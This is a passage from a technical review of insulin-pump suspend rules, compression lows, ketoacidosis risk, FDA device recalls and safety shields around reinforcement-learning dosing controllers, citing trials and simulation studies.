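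Baysal's group built a detector that looks for glucose readings that fall too fast to be physiological and show signs of recovery at least 15 minutes later. Bequette and colleagues report that it caught 88% of compression lows over 1,125 nights of home use. According to an abstract on Stanford Health Care's website, different detector settings produced 178 sets of results. If the 88% came from the best of these, the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new nights.

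Idi and colleagues tested Baysal's detector on recordings from 36 adults who each wore two sensors, which made false lows easier to identify because pressure usually affects only one sensor. The detector mostly caught more episodes than their own methods, but it raised roughly ten times as many false alarms. Their preferred method caught 55% of episodes, with about 0.3 false alarms a day. Another of the group's methods, described in *Regularized Denoising Method for Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Artifacts* (Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2025), caught 57% with 1.15 false alarms a day.

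Both of the group's methods examine a complete recording, so they can use the recovery as evidence. A pump has to act while glucose is still falling. If it treats a compression low as real, the person may end up with glucose 26 mg/dL too high. Treating a real low as a compression low is much more serious, because the pump keeps delivering insulin to someone who may be asleep and in danger. With detectors this unreliable, it usually makes sense to suspend insulin and accept some unnecessary high glucose.

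### Fourteen nights with one child

*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes how much work false lows can create for a family. The patient was a ten-year-old boy who had developed type 1 diabetes in 2022 and moved to a closed-loop system in mid-2023, partly because he had trouble sensing his own lows. The system used the CamAPS FX algorithm, so the case is only indirect evidence about PLGS.

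During 14 days at home and school, the boy's caregivers had to intervene on 12 nights, spending one to two hours on each episode. Altnickel describes a pattern in which pressure on the sensor caused a false low, the algorithm reduced or stopped insulin, and the boy's real glucose then went too high. His caregivers moved him off the sensor, checked the trend and sometimes gave a correction bolus.

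The caregivers gave 18 correction boluses over the two weeks and made more than 85 other manual entries, such as recording carbohydrates. After a correction, they typically watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes. By then the algorithm had resumed insulin delivery, which together with their bolus could have caused a real low. Alerts often came in clusters at night, and the caregivers gradually became less responsive to them.

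The boy had 14 lows, the deepest at 39 mg/dL, and 12 episodes above 250, with a peak of 419. Altnickel does not report how many of the lows were false or how many corrections followed a compression low. False lows alone are unlikely to explain the peak, because glucose would take about seven hours without insulin to rise from 150 to 419 at the pooled rate from Klonoff and colleagues. A missed meal bolus or a failing infusion set seems more likely.

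One case is enough to show that this sequence is possible and that correcting it by hand can introduce a new danger, but not how common the sequence is. Altnickel had no comparable records from before the boy used a closed loop, so the case can't show whether his care was easier then. Altnickel presents the pattern as a hypothesis for larger studies.

### Restarting the pump and eating sugar

Users who are awake often end a suspension themselves, which probably explains why most daytime suspensions in *Insulin pump therapy with automated insulin suspension in response to hypoglycemia* ended within ten minutes. Abraham and colleagues examined 20,183 predictive suspensions from their trial of the 640G and found that users ended 34% of them during the day and 12% at night. A pump log records that someone restarted insulin but usually not why. They may have just eaten, in which case restarting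 could be sensible, or they may have wrongly dismissed a real warning.

In the same records, sensor glucose fell below 54 mg/dL in 9% of suspensions. At 2.37 suspensions a day, that is about one such low every five days for the average user, even with PLGS running.

Glucose often rises after the pump restarts. Two hours after an automatic restart, it averaged 167 mg/dL during the day and 151 at night. Abraham and colleagues suspect that people ate carbohydrate during daytime suspensions. In the threshold suspend study, median glucose was 70 mg/dL after a full two-hour suspension and 148 two hours after insulin restarted. These typical values are within the target range, but some people will have gone well above it.

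Guidelines recommend 15 to 20 grams of carbohydrate for a mild or moderate low, but they do not account for insulin the pump has already withheld. Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, observed ten adults in a clinic for 20 hours. Of their 59 suspensions, 52 needed no carbohydrate and did not lead to hypoglycemia. In the other seven, staff gave a median of 9 grams, and nobody needed more.

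The insulin withheld during those seven suspensions was equivalent to another 14 grams of carbohydrate on average, so someone who followed the usual advice would get the effect of roughly 30 grams. In the two cases where staff gave 16 grams, glucose rose by 75 and 105 mg/dL. The study was small, an investigator chose the amounts, and several of the researchers worked for the insulin maker Eli Lilly, so it supports testing smaller amounts more than it establishes a new dose.

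At home, people may eat even more than the guidelines recommend. Przezak, Bielka and Molęda (2022) cite a study in *Fear of hypoglycemia* whose participants averaged 5.7 lows a week and ate an extra 600 calories. If those calories were all carbohydrate, that would be about 26 grams per low.

*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, calls eating fast-acting carbohydrate while basal insulin stays off "double treatment". If a woman eats to treat a low, it advises restarting basal insulin as soon as her glucose is back to normal. So ending a suspension early can be correct, especially if the person has already eaten.

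Relying on automatic suspension is also risky because it can fail when the person needs it. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* reports two severe lows in adults who had trouble sensing hypoglycemia. In both cases the algorithm predicted a low and suspended insulin, but the system then lost its wireless connection to the pump an hour before the emergency. Exercise probably also contributed to one of the lows, and an accidental insulin overdose to the other.

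### Does a silent stop prevent alarm fatigue?

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alarms after hearing too many. The caregivers in Altnickel's report showed signs of it, but the report covers only one child, who used a closed-loop system. The clinic study in which children slept through most individual alarms measured waking, not alarm fatigue.

The evidence that keeping suspensions silent helps is even weaker. Users in the large study rarely turned Basal-IQ off, which suggests that they found its usually silent suspensions tolerable. To measure alarm fatigue, researchers would have to randomly assign people to silent or announced suspensions and compare how the two groups respond to later alarms.

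Tandem Diabetes Care keeps the ordinary low-glucose alerts, so a deep enough compression low can still trigger a false alert during sleep. Suspending insulin silently could make double treatment more likely, because a user who doesn't know that insulin has stopped has no reason to eat less.

A stronger argument for automatic suspension is that it still works when the user ignores the alarm, as *Severe Hypoglycemia* notes. This makes a missed alarm less dangerous, whether or not suspension reduces the number of alarms.

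### Ketoacidosis in larger groups

Registries can count cases of ketoacidosis that uploaded glucose data would miss. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, compared 7,088 young people using closed-loop systems with 6,834 using a CGM and an open-loop pump. The participants came from 250 diabetes centers, mostly in German-speaking countries. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

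| Events per 100 person-years | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, all participants | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Ketoacidosis, HbA1c of 8.5% or higher | 5.25 | 1.53 |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Hypoglycemic coma | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Ketoacidosis was nearly twice as common with a closed loop as with an open loop, while hypoglycemic coma was about a third less common. The difference in severe hypoglycemia could be due to chance. PLGS users would normally belong in the open-loop group, so these figures do not measure the effect of PLGS. They also do not show that withheld insulin caused the extra ketoacidosis, because other differences between the groups may have remained.

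Trial evidence is too sparse to settle the question. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* found eight cases of ketoacidosis in six trials, with seven of the cases among people using automated delivery. It reports a rate ratio of 2.24 (95% interval 1.13 to 4.42), but eight cases are hardly enough to support an interval that narrow.

Case reviews point towards equipment failure as a cause of ketoacidosis. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* attributes the cases in its trials to failed infusion sets or people not using the system as intended. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* lists 13 cases in more than 500,000 days of closed-loop use. The closed loop was not running in six, and four involved infusion set failures. At least seven of the 11 severe lows in the same data appeared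 to follow excessive manual boluses, which suspension handles badly.

Another large study, *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), instead found a lower rate of ketoacidosis among Control-IQ users than in historical data. But it had no control group of its own, and Tandem employees were among its authors. The registry comparison is more informative because both groups received care during the same years.

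### When low glucose no longer means enough insulin

PLGS is safest when low glucose means that a person has plenty of insulin. SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, make low glucose a less reliable sign of this. In a literature review of ketoacidosis caused by these drugs, Patel and Nair (2022) explain that the loss of glucose shifts the body towards burning fat, which produces ketones. A ketogenic diet, illness, surgery or pregnancy can add to the risk of ketoacidosis.

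People taking SGLT2 inhibitors can develop ketoacidosis with glucose below 250 mg/dL, and sometimes at normal levels. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* warns that this can delay diagnosis. It also reports that adults with type 1 diabetes can reduce their total insulin dose by 10–15% on these drugs. They may therefore have less insulin in the body when the pump suspends delivery.

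In one trial described by *The efficacy and safety of SGLT2 inhibitors for adjunctive treatment*, 12 of 234 people taking an SGLT2 inhibitor with insulin had serious ketoacidosis, compared with none of 117 taking a placebo. The review links the cases it covers to triggers such as infection, pump failure and stopping insulin. *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibition in Heart Failure* also lists insulin reductions among situations that call for close monitoring.

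None of this evidence measures the effect of PLGS stopping the pump for someone taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, but the danger follows from how the rule works. The drug lowers glucose without insulin, so the forecast could fall below 80 mg/dL in a person who already has too little insulin. A two-hour stop would then increase ketone production while the glucose reading still looked reassuring.

The *UK Kidney Association Clinical Practice Guideline* (2023) recommends that people with type 1 diabetes start these drugs only under the strict direction of their diabetes team. The team would need to consider the pump's suspend settings as well as the drug dose, because a fixed rule will not adjust to the drug. They would also need to make sure the person can test for ketones.

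## Recalls and injury reports: when stopping insulin is the harm

The home trials of PLGS were too small to detect rare harm from stopping insulin. Recalls and injury reports draw on far more users, and they describe several ways a pump can wrongly stop delivering insulin. Most of these stops came from checks for hardware faults rather than from glucose forecasts, so they are better evidence of what happens when nothing restarts delivery than of how often PLGS goes wrong.

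The FDA uses the word "recall" for software updates and new instructions as well as for devices that must be sent back, and many people keep using a recalled pump. Most of the recalls below are Class I, the most serious category, which is for devices that may cause serious injury or death.

### Sensors that read too low

On November 24, 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care asked customers to throw away certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which could read lower than true glucose. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

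The FDA says the danger comes from users' treatment decisions. Someone who sees false low glucose readings for long enough may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. Some people use these sensors with a connected insulin delivery device, but the FDA does not attribute any of the injuries to automatic suspension.

A user's decisions could do more damage than a suspend rule because they may leave out more insulin. The average participant in PROLOG took roughly 25 units of bolus insulin a day. If that were split evenly across three meals, skipping the bolus for one meal would leave out about 8 units, whereas a full two-hour stop by Basal-IQ withholds about 1.8 units.

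A suspend rule also works fairly well with a sensor that reads low by a constant amount. If every reading were 50 mg/dL too low, Basal-IQ would stop insulin when true glucose was heading below 130 instead of 80. Once glucose rose, the readings would rise too and the pump would restart insulin. A sensor stuck at 60 is more dangerous because its reading never rises, so only the time cap can restart insulin. Unlike a compression low, which ends when the person rolls over, a sensor fault can keep readings low until somebody replaces the sensor.

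Abbott had recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors in July 2024 for the opposite fault. These sensors could read too high, which the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes as a risk for severe hypoglycemia. A high reading can prompt a user to take insulin they don't need, and it can also keep PLGS from suspending insulin when glucose is low. With readings 50 mg/dL too high, Basal-IQ would not act on its forecast until true glucose was heading below 30 mg/dL. Yet the FDA lists only two injuries and no deaths for this recall.

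The two recalls do not show that low readings are more dangerous than high ones. The 2024 recall involved a small number of sensors from three lots, while the later recall's list of lots fills a separate file. A recall of more sensors could involve more injuries even if each faulty sensor were less dangerous.

In both recalls, the advice was to check with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not match the person's symptoms. A finger-prick test is a good independent check, but the user has to suspect the sensor first. Someone who has trouble sensing their own lows may see 60 mg/dL on the screen, feel fine and see no reason to doubt the reading.

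A fault in a Dexcom phone app could make it keep showing an old glucose reading and fail to sound alerts, while a connected pump went on receiving correct readings directly from the transmitter. The FDA found no effect on automated dosing, but warned that users might miss a high or low or base a treatment decision on the wrong number. An override layer with accurate data can therefore still have to deal with a bolus that its user chose from an outdated reading.

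### Checks that stopped a working pump

An insulin pump also checks itself for faults, and some of these checks stop delivery when they find one. The largest injury count in these recalls comes from the check for occlusions, or blockages in insulin flow, on the Tandem Mobi, a small pump controlled from a phone. Newsroom America (2026) reported the FDA's notice that certain pumps could raise a blockage alarm when nothing was blocked. The pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery.

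By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The company recommended that people stop using the affected pumps and sent new instructions to users of all other Mobi pumps. The recall is Class I, according to the FDA listing copied in Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026).

Stopping the pump adds little harm if a blockage is real, since the insulin was not getting through anyway. But if the alarm is false, stopping the pump causes the same insulin shortage that the alarm is supposed to warn about, and the harm depends on how quickly the user responds. Newsroom America attributes the danger to repeated false alarms that nobody deals with promptly, and alarm fatigue would make such slow responses more likely.

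A year earlier, Tandem had corrected another false alarm on the Mobi, called Malfunction 12. The pump has a vibration motor that alerts the user and is separate from the mechanism that delivers insulin. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, the software monitors the electric current through the vibration motor and declares a malfunction if the current is out of range, but affected versions could do this even when the motor was working. The pump then stopped delivering insulin, disconnected from the CGM and the phone app, and would not run again. Users had to switch to a backup method of taking insulin and call the company.

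Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 4, 2025, and released a software update to fix the problem. The pump can also make sounds, so it could still have alerted the user even if the vibration motor had really failed. Continuing to deliver insulin while sounding an alarm would probably have been safer than shutting down.

With Malfunction 16, on Tandem's t:slim X2, by contrast, the fault was often real, because certain speakers had a wiring problem. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025) describes a similar check on the current through the speaker, with the same result: insulin stopped, the pump lost contact with the CGM and the app, and the user needed a replacement. The letter reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries, with no deaths.

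The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for this fault lists several Basal-IQ models among the affected devices. The same pump could therefore have a suspend rule that ended its own stops within two hours and a speaker check that stopped insulin permanently. The suspend rule's time limit does not apply to stops triggered by other parts of the software.

The speaker that failed was also the part that should have alerted the user when insulin delivery stopped. According to the FDA listing copied by Recall Atlas, Malfunction 16 prevents audible alerts. Tandem Diabetes Care advised people to turn on notifications in its phone app and to use Dexcom's app as a second source of glucose alarms. It also planned an update that would detect speaker failure earlier and provide persistent vibration alerts.

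When a pump's speaker fails, continuing the preset program and vibrating until the user arranges a replacement seems a better compromise than stopping, at least if the fault does not affect dosing. Stopping is plausible because the pump can no longer sound an alarm about a real blockage or a low, but it guarantees a loss of insulin to avoid a warning that might be missed.

### A phone app that emptied the battery

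Software that plays no part in calculating doses can also stop insulin. Tandem's t:connect phone app lets people view information from the t:slim X2 pump and control some of its functions. Version 2.7 for the iPhone, released on February 12, 2024, could crash, and the phone would then relaunch it automatically. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that this cycle kept repeating, and the extra Bluetooth traffic between phone and pump drained the pump's battery, which could shut the pump down and stop insulin delivery.

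The FDA had counted 224 injuries and no deaths by April 15, 2024. Tandem's first letter told users to install version 2.7.1, watch the battery closely, and have the pump at or near full charge before going to sleep. That made users responsible for preventing a shutdown, since a pump that shuts down overnight cannot restart itself.

The fix took several attempts. In August, Tandem warned that batteries could still run down after the update to 2.7.1 and released version 2.8.2. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) reports that on October 9, more than six months after the first letter, the company told customers to delete the app and reinstall 2.8.2.

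Engineers usually justify an override layer by its separation from the complicated software around it. Here the app could stop the suspend and dosing calculations without interfering with them directly, because it shared their battery. An override layer needs its own protected supply of everything it needs to run, including power, processor time and a working connection.

### Faults in the dosing logic

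The recalls of Control-IQ+, a newer version of Tandem's closed-loop system, concern how the system calculates the dose itself. In early 2025 Tandem found that version 7.9 of its pump software could get glucose trends wrong across a gap in CGM data if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) warns that the pump could then deliver too little insulin or too much.

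A gap in glucose readings can distort the trend. Suppose glucose is 270 mg/dL before a half-hour gap and 210 after it, a fall of 2 mg/dL a minute. Software that treated the readings as five minutes apart would calculate a fall of 12 mg/dL a minute and could cut off insulin while glucose was still high. The actual error may have been different, but any error in the trend affects every forecast based on it.

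Basal-IQ would have avoided most such cases because it does not act when the latest reading is very high or too many recent readings are missing. Not acting on incomplete data is easier to get right than reconstructing the missing readings, although a closed-loop system loses more benefit than PLGS does each time it does not act.

Only 148 pumps had the faulty software. The FDA lists 85 Mobi pumps, and its *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) adds 63 more. Tandem telephoned each customer and told them to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately but keep using the pump, which would deliver their programmed basal rates. Users lost automatic control, but they were much better off than with a dead pump because a simple program could take over from the faulty controller and keep delivering insulin.

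Another defect, described in *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, could cause Control-IQ+ pumps paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor to give an unexpected automatic correction bolus, which could lead to hypoglycemia. Tandem began the recall in August 2025, and RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* lists the quantity as 122,958. The FDA put the recall in Class II, its middle category, even though an unwanted dose can act quickly.

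PLGS would be a weak defense against this fault, because a suspension can offset only a small surplus bolus. A safeguard would have to block the bolus before delivery, for instance with a separate limit on automatic doses. It would also need to calculate the trend from the raw sensor readings with its own code. If it used the controller's trend, the mistake that caused the bolus could also cause the safeguard to allow it.

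### What the injury counts cannot show

The numbers in these notices come from reports of harm. Manufacturers must report to the FDA when they learn that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The FDA receives several hundred thousand reports a year for devices of all kinds, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

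These counts do not give reliable injury rates. The 224 injuries reported for the battery fault, divided among 85,863 copies of the app, come to about one for every 380 copies. But some injuries probably went unreported, others may have had a different cause, and the number of copies does not show how long people used the app or how often it crashed. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using such reports to estimate rates, follow changes in them over time, or compare devices. So the 1,248 injuries reported for false blockage alarms and the four for false motor failures do not show which fault is more dangerous to a person affected by it.

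The reports don't prove by themselves that a device caused the harm, either. The FDA notes that a cause is especially hard to confirm when nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. For example, someone with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis during an illness on the same day that their pump raises a false alarm.

Injury reports omit the harm that automatic suspension prevents, and this is their most important gap for judging the feature. Nobody files a report when a pump stops insulin at 2 a.m. and prevents a seizure. Trials can estimate that benefit because, unlike injury reports, they have a comparison group.

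The reports probably also miss most of the mild harm from PLGS. If a compression low triggers a suspension and the person wakes up at 190 mg/dL, the pump has worked as designed and there is little reason to report anything. The lack of a recall for bad PLGS forecasts is therefore only weak reassurance. The notices do list ways a stop can go wrong, many of which would be hard to predict from the suspend rule alone.

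### Who restarts the pump?

The stops in these recalls differ from PLGS mainly in how they end.

| Cause of the stop | What restores insulin | Longest stop if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Basal-IQ forecasts a low | The pump restarts after a higher reading or at the time cap | About two hours |
| Basal-IQ loses the sensor signal during a suspension | The pump returns to the preset program | About ten minutes |
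| The Mobi detects a blockage, real or false | The user acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery | No limit |
| The battery runs out | The user charges the pump | No limit |
| The pump detects a vibration motor or speaker fault | The user switches to another method of taking insulin | No limit |

The missing limit matters because the harm from lost insulin grows with time. Suppose someone's pump stops just as they fall asleep at 120 mg/dL. If their glucose starts to rise after an hour, at the pooled rate of 37 mg/dL per hour from Klonoff and colleagues, it will be about 155 after two hours, which is still within the target range, and 380 after eight. By then they will have been without insulin all night, and their ketones will have been rising for hours. A mistaken suspension that PLGS would end by itself becomes dangerous if the pump stays off until somebody wakes up.

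PLGS can restart insulin on its own because a new CGM reading arrives every five minutes and the pump has an acceptable program to return to. Restarting after a blockage alarm is harder because the pump can't inspect the tube. If it simply resumed and recorded insulin that never arrived, the user could think they were getting insulin. It might try a small delivery from time to time, check the flow again, and keep the alarm sounding until the user had looked at the tube. Insulin would then return within minutes after a false alarm. If the tube really was blocked, the retries would fail, but the user would be little worse off as long as the pump limited them to keep pressure from building up in the tube.

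After some faults, the pump should still wait for a person to restart it. If the mechanism that delivers insulin has failed, restarting could give a large overdose. Whether the pump should restart automatically depends on whether a wrong restart or a long stop would do harm sooner. With a faulty buzzer, the long stop clearly would.

Anyone who builds a halt into an AI controller needs to make the same choice for each fault that can trigger it. "Stop and alert the operator" covers only the first few minutes. The design also has to specify what the machine does if the operator is asleep, the alarm has failed, or this is the tenth false alarm of the week.

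### Ketones as a second check

Ketone levels indicate the danger of stopping insulin more directly than glucose levels do, but until recently people had to test ketones one sample at a time. On August 25, the FDA (2026) announced that it had authorized the Libre Duo 10 Day, the first wearable sensor to monitor glucose and ketones together. It takes both readings every minute, sends them to a smartphone and can sound an alert if ketones reach a concerning level. The FDA authorized it for people with diabetes aged two and older.

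Ketones would rise too slowly for readings to be useful in controlling most PLGS stops. At the average rate in the four-hour experiment without pump insulin, ketones would take about two and a half hours to pass 0.6 mmol/L, a common cut-off for raised ketones. Basal-IQ would already have restarted insulin by then.

The sensor should be more useful for stops with no time limit. Severe ketone levels took about 14 hours to develop in the pooled studies, so an alert at 0.6 mmol/L could give the user many hours to find a flat battery, a dead pump or a failed infusion set. Illness could shorten that time. The readings go to a phone, so they could continue after a malfunction cut the pump off from its CGM.

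Rising ketones could also reveal that a glucose reading is falsely low. Without a ketone reading, someone whose sensor reads too low might skip several doses of insulin and see nothing on the screen to make them reconsider. The check is not fully independent, though, because the same device measures both glucose and ketones, and a fault or a night spent lying on it might affect both readings. If the readings conflict, a finger-prick test with a separate meter is still the better way to find out which is right.

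It is less clear what a pump should do with the information. Suppose a person taking an SGLT2 inhibitor has a glucose of 75 mg/dL and rising ketones. PLGS would keep insulin off, but rising ketones are a sign that the person needs more insulin. The person may also need carbohydrate, which the pump can't give, so restarting insulin automatically could cause a severe low. The FDA advises people to interpret ketones together with glucose and symptoms, but a pump can't detect symptoms.

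For now, it is sensible to use ketone readings to call for help when stopping insulin may be doing harm, and to leave the restart to the existing rule or a person. The FDA based its authorization on six studies with more than 600 participants, which tested how accurate the readings were. Accurate readings don't guarantee that the alerts will reduce ketoacidosis. That will depend partly on how many people wake up when their phone sounds at night.

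## Learned dosing controllers inside safety limits

A learned controller that doses well for the patients it trained on can dose badly for someone whose body responds differently. An override layer might catch the bad doses, but it might also block good ones. The simulation study by Kwon and colleagues is the most detailed test of this. Researchers have run only small, short trials in people, often with the learned part inside a larger conventional system.

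### Trained on one patient, tested on nine others

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. "Safe" versions also penalize dangerous states and try to keep the total penalty under a limit. Kwon and colleagues tested eight of these algorithms on simulated children, adolescents and adults who had either type 1 diabetes or type 2, with type 2 simulated both with and without a pump. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly.

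For each combination of age group and diabetes type, the algorithm trained on a single virtual patient. The researchers then ran the controller, without further training, for seven simulated days on nine other virtual patients of the same kind. Every five minutes, the controller could recommend a bolus, a meal or both, but it could not change basal insulin.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time in the patients they were trained on, but only 74% to 78% of the time in new patients. The drop was between 8 and 13 percentage points, and ten points is about 2.4 hours a day. All seven also met the researchers' limit on a combined risk score for high and low glucose during training, but exceeded it on new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range only 37% of the time even in its training patients, so its time in range had little room to fall.

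Training on a single patient is a harsh test. A company would normally train on many patients, which would probably make the drop smaller. But real patients differ in ways that no simulator includes, so a controller that stayed within a safety limit throughout training could still violate it with a new patient.

### A shield that forecasts each dose

Kwon and colleagues then put a predictive shield between the controller and the patient. It works like this:

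1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield calls for 15 grams of carbohydrate and opposes any bolus, without using a forecast.
2. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the boluses that the controller rates most highly and pairs each one with every available meal size.
3. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.
4. The shield marks down any pair whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper limit set somewhat under 180.
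5. The system chooses an action using the adjusted ratings. If the shield marked nothing down, the controller's own ratings stand.

A separate fixed rule discourages larger boluses while glucose is between 70 and 180.

Penalizing an action is weaker than forbidding it. The smallest penalty the researchers used cuts the odds of an action by a factor of about 150. If the controller assigns a 99% probability to a dangerous bolus and 1% to safe alternatives, the system would still give the dangerous bolus about 40% of the time after that penalty. The next-smallest penalty reduces this to less than 1%. The researchers chose the penalty separately for each algorithm. The margin theorem does not cover a dose that the system chose despite the shield's penalty. PLGS avoids this problem because it multiplies the basal rate by zero.

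The shield stops using forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Near the limit, a little noise can turn a safe forecast into an unsafe one, and the shield would react with repeated, unnecessary corrections such as more carbohydrate. Kwon and colleagues therefore leave this range to the controller. The simulator itself rejects every bolus when glucose is below 70, but between 70 and 80 the controller can still give a small bolus that no forecast has checked.

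Basal-IQ, by contrast, is most active in that range. A steady reading of 75 mg/dL is enough to stop insulin. Reacting to noise is acceptable because an unnecessary stop usually withholds only a few minutes of basal insulin, while an unnecessary rescue means eating 15 grams of carbohydrate. A designer who makes the backup action stronger may have to make the layer less sensitive where the danger is greatest.

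The shield raised time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type.

| Diabetes type | Average change in time in range (points) | Range across the eight algorithms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | +4.5 | −0.2 to +8.1 |
| Type 2, with pump | +7.8 | +2.0 to +14.2 |
| Type 2, without pump | +4.4 | +0.7 to +11.8 |

Without a pump, three of the algorithms produced larger glucose swings with the shield than without it. Kwon and colleagues think the forced carbohydrate caused the increase.

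The researchers also simulated patients who followed only half of the recommendations, and the shield still added between 1.9 and 5.0 points on average. However, they chose the best-scoring penalty for each algorithm from the same results, which makes the gains look somewhat better than they would be in new use.

### The fixed rules prevented more lows

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a rule-based shield modeled on pump suspension. It looks at current glucose and its trend, without a forecast. In type 1 diabetes, the averages across the eight algorithms were:

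| Outcome | No shield | Rule-based shield | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 73.3% | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Frequency of lows | 11.4% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| Frequency of highs | 6.8% | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| Combined risk score (lower is better) | 7.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The researchers conclude that rule-based shielding often makes control worse. Across all three diabetes types, it lowered time in range in 18 of 24 combinations. Compared with the predictive shield, it produced fewer lows in 21 combinations and more highs in 23. The fixed rules were therefore better at preventing acute lows, which is the layer's purpose. However, they increased high glucose much more than PLGS did in home trials, most of which found no substantial increase.

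That price may have little to do with withholding insulin, because the rule-based shield could do much more than a suspend rule:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it forced the patient to eat and blocked boluses.
- Above 250, it forced a correction bolus if less than 2 units of insulin were on board.
- Below 100 and falling, it blocked boluses.

Only the last of these resembles suspension, and even that rule could not stop basal insulin. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction pushes glucose too low, the shield forces a meal, and glucose then goes too high. The meals alone could push glucose far too high, because the simulator lets a meal bypass the usual one-hour gap when glucose is below 70. The shield could therefore force another 15 grams of carbohydrate five minutes later, before the first had time to work. The predictive shield forced carbohydrate only below 60, which could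 explain part of its advantage.

In their appendix, Kwon and colleagues instead blame the highs on blocked insulin. That could have contributed, for instance when a patient needed a bolus before a meal. But their rule is almost the same as one Cameron's group simulated, which stopped basal insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, and which did about as well as the full Stanford algorithm. Kwon's group never ran their rule without the forced meals and corrections, so their result cannot show whether a layer that only withholds insulin would make a learned controller worse.

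The paper reports one exception to the predictive shield's advantage, which is that the rule-based shield can do better when the learned controller is poor. It gives PCPO and another algorithm, CUP, as examples, but its detailed results offer little support. On time in range, the rule-based shield beat the predictive one only for PCPO in type 2 patients without a pump, by 47.3% to 45.4%.

The explanation is still plausible. The predictive shield can only adjust the ratings of actions the controller proposes, so if all the doses the controller favors are bad, the shield can only choose among bad doses. A fixed rule can impose its own action. This is a good reason to keep a backup that works without the learned controller, as Simplex does.

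### How good were the forecasts?

The shield's margin of 10 mg/dL looks generous for a forecaster whose typical (root-mean-square) error over two hours was reported as 4.4 mg/dL on held-out simulated data. The researchers set the margin at about twice that error.

The errors were much larger in a separate test on unseen data. In type 1 diabetes, the average error was about 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, about a quarter of the forecasts for adults and two-fifths of those for children would be more than 10 mg/dL too high, and the theorem's guarantee would be very weak. The shield still helped in the simulator, so a forecast can be useful for ranking doses without being accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

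The forecaster also adapts to each patient by reweighting its components to fit their recent data. This reduced the average error by 2% to 4% in type 1 diabetes and by 1% to 10% in type 2. For children with type 1, the error fell only from 31.1 to 30.0 mg/dL.

Its inputs included the size and timing of the next scheduled meal, up to three hours ahead. Some of its accuracy depended on this information, which a pump rarely has. A real user would have to announce every meal long before eating and then stick to the plan.

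Kwon and colleagues compared their forecaster with two other neural networks, and it beat both. They did not compare it with a straight-line forecast, a Kalman filter or a hand-written model of insulin action, so the study does not show how much a learned forecaster improves a shield.

### Networks that copy a tested algorithm

In its first human test of a neural network controller, the University of Virginia group had the network do the work of its existing controller, which used model-predictive control to simulate the effects of possible doses and pick the best. *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (Swenson, 2024) describes the trial, in which 15 adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel while following their daily routines as closely as they could. Boris Kovatchev called it the first clinical trial of an artificial pancreas driven by a trained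 network.

The two versions performed almost identically. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports 86.1% time in range with the network and 87.5% with the older algorithm, a difference of about 17 minutes over 20 hours. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which would make it easier to run on a pump. Neither account specifies the fixed limits around the network. Fifteen people for 20 hours each is only 12.5 days of use, far too little to reveal a rare bad dose.

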